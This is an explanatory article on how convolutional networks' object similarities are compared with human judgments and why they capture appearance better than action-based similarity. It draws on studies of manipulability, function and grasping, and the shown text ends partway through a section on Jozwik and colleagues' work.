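# Why image-trained convolutional networks miss human object similarity judgments that depend on action

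## How a network's object similarities are compared with people's

Object similarity judgments are people's reports of how alike things are. Psychologists use them as indirect evidence of how people represent objects in the mind. Two objects can be alike in colour, outline, surface and parts, which a photograph shows, or in how people hold, move and use them. For example, a tennis racket and a baseball bat don't look much alike, but people swing both at a ball.

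Since the mid-2010s, researchers have compared people's judgments of object similarity with the internal representations of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image-processing networks that learn to name the object in a photograph. These networks predict much of the similarity that depends on appearance but less of the similarity that depends on action. To test this, researchers measure object similarities in a network and in people, then calculate how closely the two agree.

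### From a photograph to a list of numbers

A CNN receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the strengths of red, green and blue. The first layer slides a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. For example, in one colour channel, a 3×3 filter might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The sum is 3 over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, 0 over an even patch, and −3 over the mirror image of the first patch. This filter therefore picks out one kind of vertical edge, and its results at all positions form a "feature map" of where such edges lie.

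*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes the steps that follow. Rectification sets the negative values to zero. Max-pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map, which shrinks the map and makes the exact position of an edge matter less. The next layer applies new filters to the pooled maps, and the cycle repeats. Units deeper in the network therefore respond to more complex patterns over a larger part of the picture. The design grew out of Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats, where they found some cells that respond to a bar of light at one place and others that tolerate small shifts in its position.

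The network learns its filters during training. Until 2012, mainstream computer vision used hand-made features and trained only the classifier on top of them, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*. AlexNet, the eight-layer CNN that won that year's ImageNet competition, learned its filters and its classifier together from raw pixels. Five of its layers are convolutional. The other three are fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. The last of these has 1,000 units, one for each label.

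The penultimate layer, the one just before the labels, usually matters most for similarity. In AlexNet this layer has 4,096 units, so each photograph becomes a list of 4,096 numbers, called its features. The network's measure of how similar two photographs are is how similar their lists are.

Studies differ on which layer best matches people's judgments. In *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) found that AlexNet's match with people rose with depth, peaked at the penultimate layer and fell at the label outputs. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that the raw label scores matched people better than the penultimate layer did in networks with the standard training. The results may differ because the first study had people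 compare animals with animals and fruits with fruits, while the second used objects from different categories. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used the penultimate layer for all of their 162 models, 99 of them convolutional, because it lies closest to the network's output. A safer course is to pick the layer that matches people best on one set of objects and report its score on another.

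### What the training supplies

Most of the CNNs in this literature were trained on the ImageNet challenge data, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with one of 1,000 labels. Online workers checked that the photographs matched their labels. The categories do not overlap, but they sample the world unevenly, since 120 of them are dog breeds.

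During training, the last layer turns each photograph into 1,000 scores, one for each label. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability. The loss is 6.9 when the network spreads its probability evenly, with 0.001 on each label, and falls to 0.69 when the correct label's probability is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection of photographs.

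The cross-entropy loss used in training depends only on the probability the network gives the correct label. If the network gives "hammer" a probability of 0.6 for a photograph of a hammer, the loss is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 goes to "hatchet" or to "hen". Training therefore does not directly reward the network for representing hammers and hatchets as similar. If the network does represent them as similar, it is because their photographs share patterns that were useful for telling labels apart.

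The labels carry no meaning for the network. A person who reads "hammer" can think of a weight at the end of a handle, a swing and a nail, but the network gets an index between 1 and 1,000, and shuffling all the names would not change its training. Such a network has "visual features only" in the sense that it receives only pixels and label numbers. The pixels can still carry some information about action, since some photographs show a hand around a tool and the shape of a handle is a clue to the grip. This information affects the features only to the extent that it helps to separate one label from another.

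The same restriction holds for image-trained networks in general. This wider class includes networks without convolution and networks that learn from unlabeled images, but excludes networks that also learn from captions.

### Ways of asking people

The simplest method is to show people two pictures and ask them to rate how similar they are. Peterson and colleagues did this with six sets of 120 photographs (animals, cars, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set), on a scale from 0, "not similar at all", to 10, "very similar". A set of *n* objects has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so each set had 7,140 pairs and, at ten ratings a pair, took 71,400 ratings. The number of ratings needed grows roughly with the square of the number of objects. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) also point out in *Inverse MDS* that people's use of the scale may drift over a long session, because they can't see their earlier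 ratings.

Sorting objects into piles is much faster, at one placement per object. But one person's piles give only two values for each pair, same or different, so a slight difference between piles counts as much as a large one. Arranging pictures on a screen, with similar things close together, records degrees of similarity, and each placement sets a distance to every picture already there. But because a screen is flat, no more than three points on it can all be equally far from one another, so a person who finds four objects equally different cannot show it. To address this, Kriegeskorte and Mur have people arrange the whole set first and then a series of subsets. For each new round, a program selects items that were placed close together before, and the person spreads them over the full screen. The program then combines all the rounds into one estimate for each pair.

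In the last method, people see three objects and pick the odd one out, which also identifies the pair they think belongs together. They don't use a rating scale, so it doesn't matter that one person's 7 is another person's 5, an advantage that *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) stresses. The third object supplies a context for comparing the other two. Some triplets are easy, such as Muttenthaler and colleagues' example of a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but their example of a knife, a table and a candelabra has more than one reasonable answer.

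All of these methods usually reduce similarity to one number per pair, which is a simplification. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) notes that similarity has no single definition and shifts with context. It can also depend on the direction of the comparison. In an example that Kriegeskorte and Mur repeat, people may judge Korea to be more like China than China is like Korea.

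### The THINGS choices

The largest set of such judgments covers THINGS, a database of photographs of 1,854 object concepts, each named by a noun in American English. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, collected odd-one-out choices through an online marketplace, using one photograph for each concept. After excluding workers who answered too fast or too repetitively, they had 4.70 million choices from 12,340 people. The typical answer took just under three seconds.

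The instructions told people to attend to the object but did not suggest what should make one the odd one out. A worker could judge by colour on one trial, by kind on the next and by use on a third. These spontaneous similarity judgments therefore mix appearance and action, and any analysis of action has to separate the two afterwards.

The 4.70 million choices cover less than 0.5% of the 1.06 billion possible triplets. Each pair of objects appeared together only about eight times, too few to estimate their similarity directly from the counts. Hebart and colleagues instead fitted a model that describes every object by 66 non-negative numbers, one for each dimension, and predicts the choices from them. Many of the dimensions are easy to name, such as "colourful" or "animal-related". Researchers who need a similarity for every pair often use this fitted description instead of the raw choices.

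### Comparing two tables

A network's features and a person's choices have no units in common, so representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the two systems' dissimilarity matrices instead. A dissimilarity matrix is a square table with the same objects along both sides, and each cell records how different a system's responses to two objects are. The diagonal is zero and the two halves mirror each other, so the comparison uses only the cells above the diagonal.

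Each entry in a network's dissimilarity matrix is usually one minus the Pearson correlation between two objects' feature lists. It is 0 when the lists rise and fall together, 1 when they are uncorrelated and 2 when they are exact opposites. The researcher then correlates the network's matrix with the human one, cell by cell. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend a rank correlation for this step because there is seldom reason to expect the two scales to be proportional, and it is enough that they order the pairs alike. Spearman's correlation, which is Pearson's computed on ranks, is the common choice. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, use this same procedure and point out that it fits no parameters to the human data.

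In this example, a tennis racket, a baseball bat, a frying pan and a kettle make six pairs. All the dissimilarities below are invented to show the arithmetic. The two pieces of sports equipment are closest together in the human values, but in the network's values the racket is closest to the pan, since both have a flat round head on a handle.

| Pair | People | Rank | Network | Rank | Squared rank difference |
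|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| racket, bat | 0.20 | 1 | 0.55 | 3 | 4 |
| pan, kettle | 0.35 | 2 | 0.45 | 2 | 0 |
| racket, pan | 0.70 | 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 4 |
| bat, pan | 0.75 | 4 | 0.60 | 4 | 0 |
| racket, kettle | 0.90 | 5 | 0.80 | 5 | 0 |
| bat, kettle | 0.95 | 6 | 0.90 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8. With *m* pairs and no ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*m*(*m*² − 1)). Here that is 1 − 48/210, or about 0.77. Six pairs are far too few for a real study. Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20 objects to test a correlation by shuffling the labels.

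### Odd-one-out accuracy

The same two tables can be used to answer odd-one-out questions by finding the most similar pair among three objects and choosing the remaining one. Muttenthaler and colleagues do this for networks using cosine similarity, which is like Pearson's correlation but without subtracting each list's mean. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the network's choice matches the person's.

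For the racket, the bat and the pan, people's closest pair is racket and bat (0.20), so the pan is odd. The network's closest pair is racket and pan (0.30), so the bat is odd. Of the four triplets that the four objects allow, the network agrees with people on two:

- racket, bat, kettle: the kettle is odd for both;
- bat, pan, kettle: the bat is odd for both;
- racket, bat, pan: people leave out the pan, the network the bat;
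- racket, pan, kettle: people leave out the racket, the network the kettle.

The network's accuracy is 50 per cent, while the correlation from the same numbers was 0.77. The two scores are on different scales, so one study's correlation is not comparable with another's accuracy. Both errors come from a single pair, the racket and the pan, which are too close together in the network's table. A fairly high overall correlation can hide this kind of failure if most of the other pairs are easy.

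Blind guessing among three objects gives an accuracy of one third. This baseline can be slightly higher for a model that reads the question and answers with a position, such as "the second picture". *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports that one position held the right answer in 39 per cent of its object triplets, and that several small models scored 39 per cent by choosing nearly the same position every time. This bias doesn't affect a rule that works from feature lists, because the rule doesn't use position.

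### Fitted readouts

RSA and the plain odd-one-out rule weight all features equally. A readout is a simple fitted model, usually linear, that learns a weight for each feature from human data before similarities are computed. Suppose two of a network's features respond to a flat round head and a taped grip, with values of (3, 2) for the racket, (0, 2) for the bat and (3, 0) for the pan. If similarity is the sum of the products, racket and pan score 9, racket and bat score 4, and the bat is odd. If the readout cuts the first feature's weight to 0.2, racket and pan score only 1.8 while racket and bat still score 4, so the pan is odd, as it was for people. The readout only reweights what the network already extracted from the pictures.

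Peterson and colleagues fit one weight per feature in this way. Muttenthaler and colleagues fit a full matrix, which can also mix features. They turn the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities with the same softmax function used in training, and look for the matrix that makes people's actual choices most probable. In the toy case, changing the weight raises the probability of people's answer from under 1 per cent to 89 per cent.

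With thousands of features to weight, a fit can succeed by memorising the data. Both groups therefore penalise large weights and test on judgments that the fit did not use. Muttenthaler and colleagues use a stricter test that holds out whole objects, so no photograph used in the fitting appears in the evaluation. A readout can also predict a single property instead of similarity, such as whether an object fits in the hand. Researchers disagree about how much a fitted score reveals about the network, and *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* argues that the best-fitting model is not necessarily the right one.

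### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling estimates the score that a perfect model of the group would get, which is below 1 because people disagree with each other and the measurements are noisy. For RSA, Nili and colleagues bracket it between two values. Correlating each person's matrix with the average of everybody's gives an estimate that is too high, because the average includes that person. Leaving the person out of the average gives an estimate that is too low. The invented score of 0.77 would be nearly as good as a model can do if the ceiling were 0.80, but would leave something to explain if it were 0.95.

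For the THINGS choices, Hebart and colleagues gave the same 1,000 triplets to many different people and found a ceiling of about 68 per cent. The useful range for a network therefore runs from 33 to 68 per cent, and an accuracy of 50 per cent is a little under halfway up it. They also gave some people the same triplet twice, and these people repeated their choice 86 per cent of the time. Memory may have helped, since the second showing came only 16 to 20 triplets after the first. Even so, the gap between 68 and 86 per cent suggests that a good part of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people rather than carelessness, and a network that gives everyone the same answer cannot capture those differences.

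The 68 per cent agreement between people is an average over all kinds of triplets. People may agree more often when the choice depends on appearance, and less often when one person considers how an object is held and another considers where it is kept. A low score on triplets that depend on action counts against a network only to the extent that people agree on those triplets.

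## Manipulability, function and affordance in human similarity judgments

Objects can be similar in manner of manipulation, which is how people hold and move them, or in function, which is what they are for. Caglar, Walbrin and colleagues (2025), in *Object-directed action representations are componentially built in parietal cortex*, use a corkscrew, a screwdriver and a bottle opener to distinguish the two. People twist a corkscrew and a screwdriver in much the same way, but for different purposes. A bottle opener has a function close to the corkscrew's, but people lever it instead of twisting it. *Cognitive neuropsychological and neuroanatomic predictors of naturalistic action performance* describes a test for stroke patients in which a computer keyboard and a piano share a manner of manipulation, while an air conditioner and a fan share a function.

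Brain damage can impair knowledge of how objects are handled more than knowledge of what they are for. *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* cites earlier experiments in which people with apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement, had trouble deciding which two of three objects people handle alike but did relatively well at deciding which two share a function. The paper also reports on a patient, AA, who matched objects by function about as well as healthy people did (87 per cent against 89) but scored 60 per cent against their 93 on questions about the movements that tools require. But AA also had some trouble with function, scoring 73 per cent on questions about what tools are for, all of which the healthy group answered correctly.

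### Grasping, handling and acting on things

Graspability is whether a person can hold an object in the hand, though rating studies usually treat it as a matter of degree. *Exploring word memorability* uses ratings with separate scores for how easily a person can grasp an object with one hand and how easily they can mime its use.

Manipulability covers both graspability and manner of manipulation, and studies differ in how they ask people to rate it. Raters for *An Ecological Alternative to Snodgrass & Vanderwart*, a collection of 360 photographs, judged how necessary a human hand is for the object to perform its function. Raters for *The China Image Set (CIS)* judged how easily they could grasp or use the object with their hands. A paperweight works without anyone touching it but is easy to grasp, so it would probably score low on the first question and high on the second. Two studies that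 control for "manipulability" can therefore be controlling for different things.

An action effector is something people use to act on other things. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* divides its pictures by whether they show effectors. A hammer is an effector because it acts directly on a nail, and the hand is also an effector. People can grasp and lift a drinking glass, but they don't usually use it to act on other objects, and a bed is too large to grasp.

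An affordance is an action that an object or place makes possible for a given agent. For example, an adult can walk up a step that a toddler has to climb. In *Body size as a metric for the affordable world*, imagining a body of a different size shifted people's boundary between objects that seemed to offer actions and those that didn't. Vaziri-Pashkam, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Object Affordances through the window of Verb Usage Patterns and Behavior*, showed people pictures of THINGS objects and asked which actions and body parts they associated with each. Many objects that are not tools were strongly associated with an action, and although people named the hand most often, they often named other body parts too. Most experiments on action and similarity cover only the hand, so they probably miss some ways that action makes objects alike.

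### Sorting 80 objects three ways

Almeida, Fracasso and colleagues (2023), in *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing*, measured three kinds of similarity separately for 80 common manipulable objects. Sixty people each sorted the objects' names into piles three times, by visual properties, by manner of manipulation and by function. The researchers used names because people might have sorted pictures by the details of the particular object shown.

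Each pair's similarity is the fraction of the 60 people who put both objects in the same pile. For example, if 45 of them put the corkscrew and the screwdriver together when sorting by manipulation (an invented figure), the pair's similarity is 0.75 and its dissimilarity is 0.25. Almeida and colleagues then applied non-metric multidimensional scaling to each of the three dissimilarity matrices. This method positions the objects along a few dimensions so that the distances between them come in nearly the same order as their dissimilarities. The team kept the smallest number of dimensions that brought the remaining mismatch, called "stress", below 0.1.

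A second group of 43 people saw the ten most extreme objects from each end of a dimension and suggested labels for the difference between the two sets. They largely agreed on labels for most dimensions, but agreement on the most popular label for the fifth visual dimension was only about 20 per cent.

| Basis for sorting | Dimensions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 5 | metal or other materials; elongated or round; size |
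| Manipulation | 6 | power or precision grip; force or dexterity; rotation |
| Function | 4 | cooking or sports; kitchen or office |

A power grip presses an object against the palm, as when someone holds an apple. A precision grip holds it between the thumb and fingers, as with a pencil.

Almeida and colleagues next tested whether new participants could learn the dimensions, with ten people for each. On each trial, a person read the name of an object and decided which of two others it was closer to. These two came from opposite ends of the dimension, such as a pepper grinder and a horn for "cooking or sports". People knew whether the dimension concerned vision, manipulation or function, but not its label. They trained with feedback on 50 objects, then judged the remaining 30 without feedback. The closer a new object lay to one end of the dimension, the more often people matched it to the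 object from that end. People who trained on randomly shuffled scores, or on how common each word is, did not generalise to new objects in this way.

These results show that people agree on how to order objects by handling and can apply that ordering to new cases. But they sorted by handling because the experimenters told them to. Someone asked only "which of these is the odd one out?" may ignore handling.

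The team's brain-imaging experiment avoids this problem. Another 26 people looked at greyscale pictures of the 80 objects and only said whether each was an object or an animal. For every one of the 15 dimensions, activity somewhere in the brain rose or fell with the objects' scores, though two dimensions passed only a more lenient statistical threshold. The dimension for power or precision grip predicted activity in parietal areas that help shape the hand for a grasp. No manipulation dimension predicted activity in the left inferior parietal lobule, where the team had expected it because that region is involved in skilled object use.

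Appearance might explain these brain responses, although instructions can't. Almeida and colleagues fitted separate statistical models for vision, manipulation and function, so the manipulation model did not control for the visual dimensions. Some dimensions correlate across these categories. For instance, most kitchen utensils are metal, which links a visual dimension to a functional one. Researchers have since used readouts from networks to predict the same dimensions, and this overlap matters there too.

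### Objects that people handle alike tend to look alike

Manufacturers design objects to suit the way people will use them. A long handle and a heavy head make a hammer good for swinging, and an axe has a similar build for a similar reason. If people judge the two to be alike, they could be basing that judgment on the objects' shape, the way they are swung, or both.

Caglar and colleagues point out that this link is stronger for some objects than for others. They asked 30 people how central an object's pattern of movement is to its function. A hammer, a toothbrush or a fork works only when moved in one or a few ways. A book is just as graspable, but people can read it while holding it and turning its pages in many ways. Because the link varies, experimenters can look for objects that are similar in handling but not in appearance, or the reverse.

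To measure handling in more detail, the team divided it into 54 basic postures and movements of the fingers, hand, wrist and arm. Eighty-seven people judged which of these play a part in grasping or using each object, and the team calculated the similarity of 33 objects from their answers. The resulting clusters agreed closely with those from Almeida and colleagues' manipulation piles, scoring 0.12 on a scale from 0 (identical groupings) to 1 (completely different), far better than chance. This supports the idea that people who sort objects by handling think about movements, though the people in both studies also knew what the objects look like.

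The team then scanned 25 people as they classified pictures as animals or tools. Activity in the left supramarginal gyrus, part of the inferior parietal lobule, tracked how similar the movements were. Visual similarity did not account for activity there, whether measured by Almeida and colleagues' visual piles or by any of three CNNs (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50). In visual areas, both movement similarity and the visual measures predicted activity, as one would expect if similarly shaped objects tend to be handled in similar ways.

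The three CNNs are a weak control because Caglar and colleagues took features only from the first pooling layer, which responds to edges and other simple patterns more than to whole objects. The visual piles are a better control, since people can consider an object's whole shape when they sort. The team also repeated the experiment with 12 new people and nine objects, chosen to minimize the correlation between movement and appearance, and the movements again predicted activity in the left supramarginal gyrus. This is good evidence that the brain represents handling separately from appearance. It doesn't show that handling affects similarity judgments, because nobody in the scanner compared one object with another.

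### Mugs and wooden blocks

Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Object Space is Embodied*, tested similarity judgments without telling people to think about action. Twelve students made odd-one-out choices among ImageNet photographs of 22 coffee mugs. Because every object was a mug, differences between kinds of object could not influence the choices. A separate group of 19 students answered 141 questions about how they would pick up and use each mug, such as which fingers would touch it and which way the hand would move.

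Xu and colleagues converted the answers into "action atoms", each describing one aspect of handling. Some, which they call "affordance" atoms (a narrower use of the word than usual), describe the grip, such as a power grasp with the thumb opposite the fingers. Others, which they call "situatedness" atoms, describe the object's position relative to the person, including its distance, the orientation of the hand and the direction of movement. For each atom, they calculated how much every pair of mugs differed.

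The last step was a regression, which finds the weighted sum of these differences that best predicts how dissimilar people judged each pair to be. Its R² is the share of the variation in the judgments that the prediction explains, and adjusted R² corrects for the number of predictors. To control for appearance, Xu and colleagues calculated each pair's dissimilarity in each of AlexNet's eight layers.

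They repeated the procedure with 24 novel objects, angular wooden-looking blocks about the size of an apple. Nobody had ever used one, so knowledge of their normal use could not affect the results.

| Predictors | Mugs, adjusted R² | Blocks, adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|
| All action atoms | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Grip atoms only | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Position and movement atoms only | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| AlexNet layers only | 0.17 | 0.07 |

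For the mugs, adding the action atoms to the AlexNet layers raised R² by 0.49. Xu and colleagues conclude that action contributes to similarity largely independently of appearance. They reached the same conclusion when they tried to rebuild the map of people's judgments from the main components of the action ratings and of AlexNet's features. The best match to the full seven-dimensional map used three action components and four visual ones.

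A more cautious reading seems warranted because, for the mugs, grip atoms add only about 0.05 to what the position and movement atoms already explain (0.57 against 0.52). Most of the result therefore depends on how each mug was placed in its photograph. People's choices grouped the mugs mainly by camera angle and by whether the handle pointed left or right. These differences change how a person would reach for the mug, but they are also plainly visible, so someone could group the right-facing handles without thinking about hands.

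The blocks provide stronger evidence for grip, which adds about 0.21 to position and movement. But here too, the main groups differed visibly, with rod-like blocks in one and chunky blocks in the other.

### How well AlexNet controls for appearance

Xu and colleagues' conclusion depends on AlexNet capturing the visual similarity that people see, and there are two reasons to doubt this. First, AlexNet was trained to give every coffee mug the same label, whichever way the handle points, so handle direction was of little use in training. If people notice the direction and AlexNet's representations mostly leave it out, the effect of a visible difference will appear in the regression as an effect of action.

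The second reason is that the regression was more flexible with the action atoms than with AlexNet. Each layer of AlexNet entered as a single predictor, with all its units counting equally, while each action atom had its own weight. The mugs had 32 atoms, described for both hands and for two purposes (moving the mug and using it), which gives up to 128 predictors for 231 pairs. Adjusted R² corrects for the number of predictors, but not for the fact that the units within AlexNet's layers weren't weighted individually. Fitting weights to AlexNet's units and testing them on mugs left out of the fit would give a fairer comparison.

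This problem is especially serious in studies of what CNNs miss, because a CNN can't serve as the measure of all visible information when the question is whether it misses some of it. Separate human ratings of visual similarity and direct measurements of camera angle, handle direction and outline would be better controls.

Nobody mentioned action to the people who compared the mugs, and different people rated the handling, so the result can't come from instructions or from one task influencing the other. For the blocks, the same 16 people gave both kinds of rating, so one task could have influenced the other. *Square bananas, blue horses* suggests that such influence is possible. People compared pictures of oddly shaped or coloured animals and fruit with the typical ones they imagined. Those who had first done a task about manipulation judged the two to be more similar than people who had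 done no earlier task.

### Similarity without a judgment

Valério, Peres and colleagues (2025), in *Neural and behavioral similarity-driven tuning curves for manipulable objects*, measured how easily people confuse manipulable objects. Their similarity scores came from an earlier study in which 130 people listed features of 80 objects, such as "made of metal" or "used for cutting". Two objects scored higher the more features they shared, weighted by how often people mentioned them. The team used these scores to choose pairs at four levels of similarity. For scissors, the partners from most to least similar were a knife, a grater, a sponge and a match.

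People then watched a rapid series of pictures, such as five to nine different pairs of scissors followed by a knife, and pressed a button as soon as the object changed. In the first experiment, they took an average of 449 milliseconds to notice a change to the most similar object and 417 for the least similar. They also missed more of the changes to very similar objects. Times for the two middle levels of similarity were almost the same (426 and 425 milliseconds), so response times did not fall evenly as similarity decreased. A second experiment with new people and new pairs gave much the same pattern.

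The brain-imaging version used the fact that a brain area responds less when it keeps receiving the same kind of input. The response recovers when the object changes, and a larger recovery suggests that the area represents the two objects more differently. In several visual and occipito-parietal areas, the recovery was smaller when the two objects were more similar.

Similarity among manipulable objects therefore affects perception even when people aren't asked to judge it. But the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from action, because only 6.3 per cent of the features were about action, compared with 36 per cent about appearance and 19.8 per cent about function. A knife and scissors are both metal, have blades and cut, and any of these similarities could slow people down.

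### Foods that people hold like tools

People pick up many foods and move them in regular ways but don't think of them as tools, so food provides a different test. Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, compare dipping a French fry in ketchup with dipping a brush in paint. They used 48 greyscale pictures in six groups of eight: foods that people eat with their hands, tools for preparing food, tools for use on one's own body, other tools, manipulable objects that are not tools, and animals. Each group had a similar mix of long and compact shapes at similar angles, so elongation could not separate foods and tools from animals.

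Online participants picked the odd one out of three pictures, some while ignoring shape and others while ignoring the kind of object. When people ignored shape, their choices correlated at 0.84 with a simple model that places foods between animals and a group of tools and other objects, and at only 0.07 with elongation. When people ignored the kind of object, their choices correlated at 0.52 with elongation but still at 0.45 with the model based on kind. Either people couldn't fully set aside what the objects were, or the kinds of object still differed in finer details of shape, such as the limbs of animals.

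These choices show that people judge graspable foods to be more similar to tools than animals are, but action may not be the reason, since foods and tools are also both inanimate, for example. More direct evidence comes from other participants' ratings of action, which covered how much the arm moves, how much force an object needs, how much the hand touches it and how near the body people use it. On these ratings, foods were close to tools that people use on their own bodies and apart from the other tools. Foods scored lowest of all on how central the movement is to the function, presumably because food nourishes people however they hold it.

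In the scanner, 20 people saw the same pictures. The areas that were more active for foods than for animals partly overlapped with those that were more active for tools than for animals. The overlap was about 43 per cent of the combined area in lateral visual cortex, 36 per cent in ventral visual cortex and 20 per cent in a parietal region. Ritchie and colleagues also tested CORnet, an image-trained CNN modelled on the primate visual system. Its similarities correlated with people's choices and with activity in the two visual regions, but people's choices about the kind of object uniquely explained more of the brain activity than CORnet did.

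The experiment used only foods that people eat with their hands, so it can't separate the effect of being graspable from the effect of being food. In *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues (2025) found that the lateral area that responds to food partly overlaps with the area for tools and manipulable objects, but found no significant overlap with the area for hands. The tool and hand areas did overlap. Foods may therefore resemble tools in being graspable, but not in being action effectors, a property that tools share with hands.

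### Comparing judgments with recorded grasps

Most of these studies rely on what people say they would do with an object. Soltani Tehrani, Woodard and colleagues (2026), in *Object representations in the human parietal and occipito-temporal cortices*, recorded people's hand movements as they grasped and held 64 3D-printed objects. They also collected odd-one-out choices from pictures of the same objects, and scanned people as they looked at each object and then grasped it.

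When people only looked at the objects, activity in the lateral occipital cortex, a visual area that responds to objects, was more closely related to the odd-one-out choices than to the grasps. The anterior intraparietal area, which is involved in grasping, did not show this pattern. When people grasped the objects, activity in this area was related to both the grasps and the choices. The link between judged similarity and the grasping area thus appeared when people used their hands, but people who compare photographs only look. That is a reason not to assume that handling plays a large part in every odd-one-out choice, even when all the objects are easy to grasp.

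## How well image-trained networks predict overall similarity

Image-trained networks predict a moderate share of people's spontaneous similarity judgments, and much of what they miss is unrelated to action. For example, they often fail to reproduce the distinctions people make between kinds of animal. A low score on a set of tools could be part of this general shortfall, so it doesn't show that a network specifically misses similarities in how people handle the tools.

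### Animals, cars and furniture

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016), in *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, compared three CNNs with people's ratings of how similar pairs of animal photographs were, using 120 photographs. They calculated a network's similarity for each pair by multiplying its two feature lists number by number and adding up the products. Similarities from VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN, explained 43 per cent of the variance in people's ratings, compared with 35 per cent for GoogLeNet and 32 per cent for a version of AlexNet. Hand-made features of the kind common before 2012 explained less than 1 per cent.

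People's ratings formed nine clear clusters of animals within a few larger groups. VGG-16's similarities also placed zebras close to other zebras, but the larger groups were mostly missing. When the team later used VGG-16's features to sort new animal photographs into three groups, primates were grouped with four-legged animals.

The missing structure might still have been present in the features, but with too little influence on the total. To find out, the team gave each feature its own weight:

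*s*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ᵢₖ *f*ⱼₖ

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the predicted similarity of photographs *i* and *j*, *f*ᵢₖ is the value of feature *k* for photograph *i*, and *w*ₖ is that feature's weight. Setting every weight to 1 gives the raw similarity. A regression finds the weights that best predict people's ratings. With fitted weights, VGG-16 explained 84 per cent of the variance in ratings for pairs left out of the fit, and its predictions reproduced most of the human clusters. The same fit explained less than 1 per cent when the team shuffled the features between photographs, so the gain wasn't just due to having thousands of adjustable weights.

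Peterson and colleagues extended the method to the six sets of photographs described earlier. The table shows the variance explained by VGG-16, the best of their networks, and how consistent the human ratings were. The raw score for animals is higher than in 2016, probably because this time the team put all the features on a common scale first.

| Set | Human reliability | Raw features | Reweighted, new photographs | Reweighted, new pairs |
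|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Cars | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The two reweighted columns differ in whether the test photographs were also used in the fit. A "new pair" might be a chair and a table that were both used in the fit, but never paired with each other. In the "new photographs" column, none of the test photographs were used in the fit, and the gains are much smaller. For furniture, the score is 0.67 for new pairs and 0.35 for new photographs.

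Furniture also has the lowest raw score, even allowing for how much people disagree about it. This may be because people judge furniture partly by its use, since they sit on chairs and put things on tables, but it could also reflect the training data. The networks' 1,000 labels included 120 dog breeds, so they were trained extensively to tell animals apart. That may have helped with the animal photographs, even though none of them showed a dog.

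Weights fitted to one set of photographs transferred poorly to others. Those fitted to animals explained only 2 per cent of the variance for furniture, compared with 19 per cent for the raw features. Peterson and colleagues also report that weights fitted to any five sets explained 53 to 63 per cent of the variance in the sixth. This is hard to reconcile with their other results, because weights fitted to the five other sets explained 63 per cent of the variance for fruits, while weights fitted to other photographs of fruit explained only 36 per cent.

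Reweighting did carry over to new photographs in an experiment with 2,880 people. Participants learned by trial and error to sort new pictures into groups based on a network's similarities. They learned more accurately when the groups came from reweighted features than when they came from raw ones. In the 2016 study, however, reweighting lowered the features' score for classifying 19 kinds of animal from 0.94 to 0.89, so the weights that suit human similarity are not quite the ones that suit labelling.

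### Adding people's categories

In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017) asked what kind of information the networks lacked. Sixteen people arranged 92 pictures of people, animals, natural objects and manmade objects on a screen by similarity, without being told which properties to use. Fifteen of them said they had arranged the pictures by category, and most said they had used shape and colour within each category.

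Other participants described the same pictures in words. Some words named visible features, such as "eye", "red" or "curved". Others named broad ("organism"), basic ("face") or narrow ("great dane") categories. Each word gives a dissimilarity matrix, in which a pair of pictures scores 0 if the word fits both or neither and 1 if it fits only one. Jozwik and colleagues fitted weights for these matrices, and for the features of AlexNet and VGG-16, on 84 pictures at a time and tested them on the other eight.

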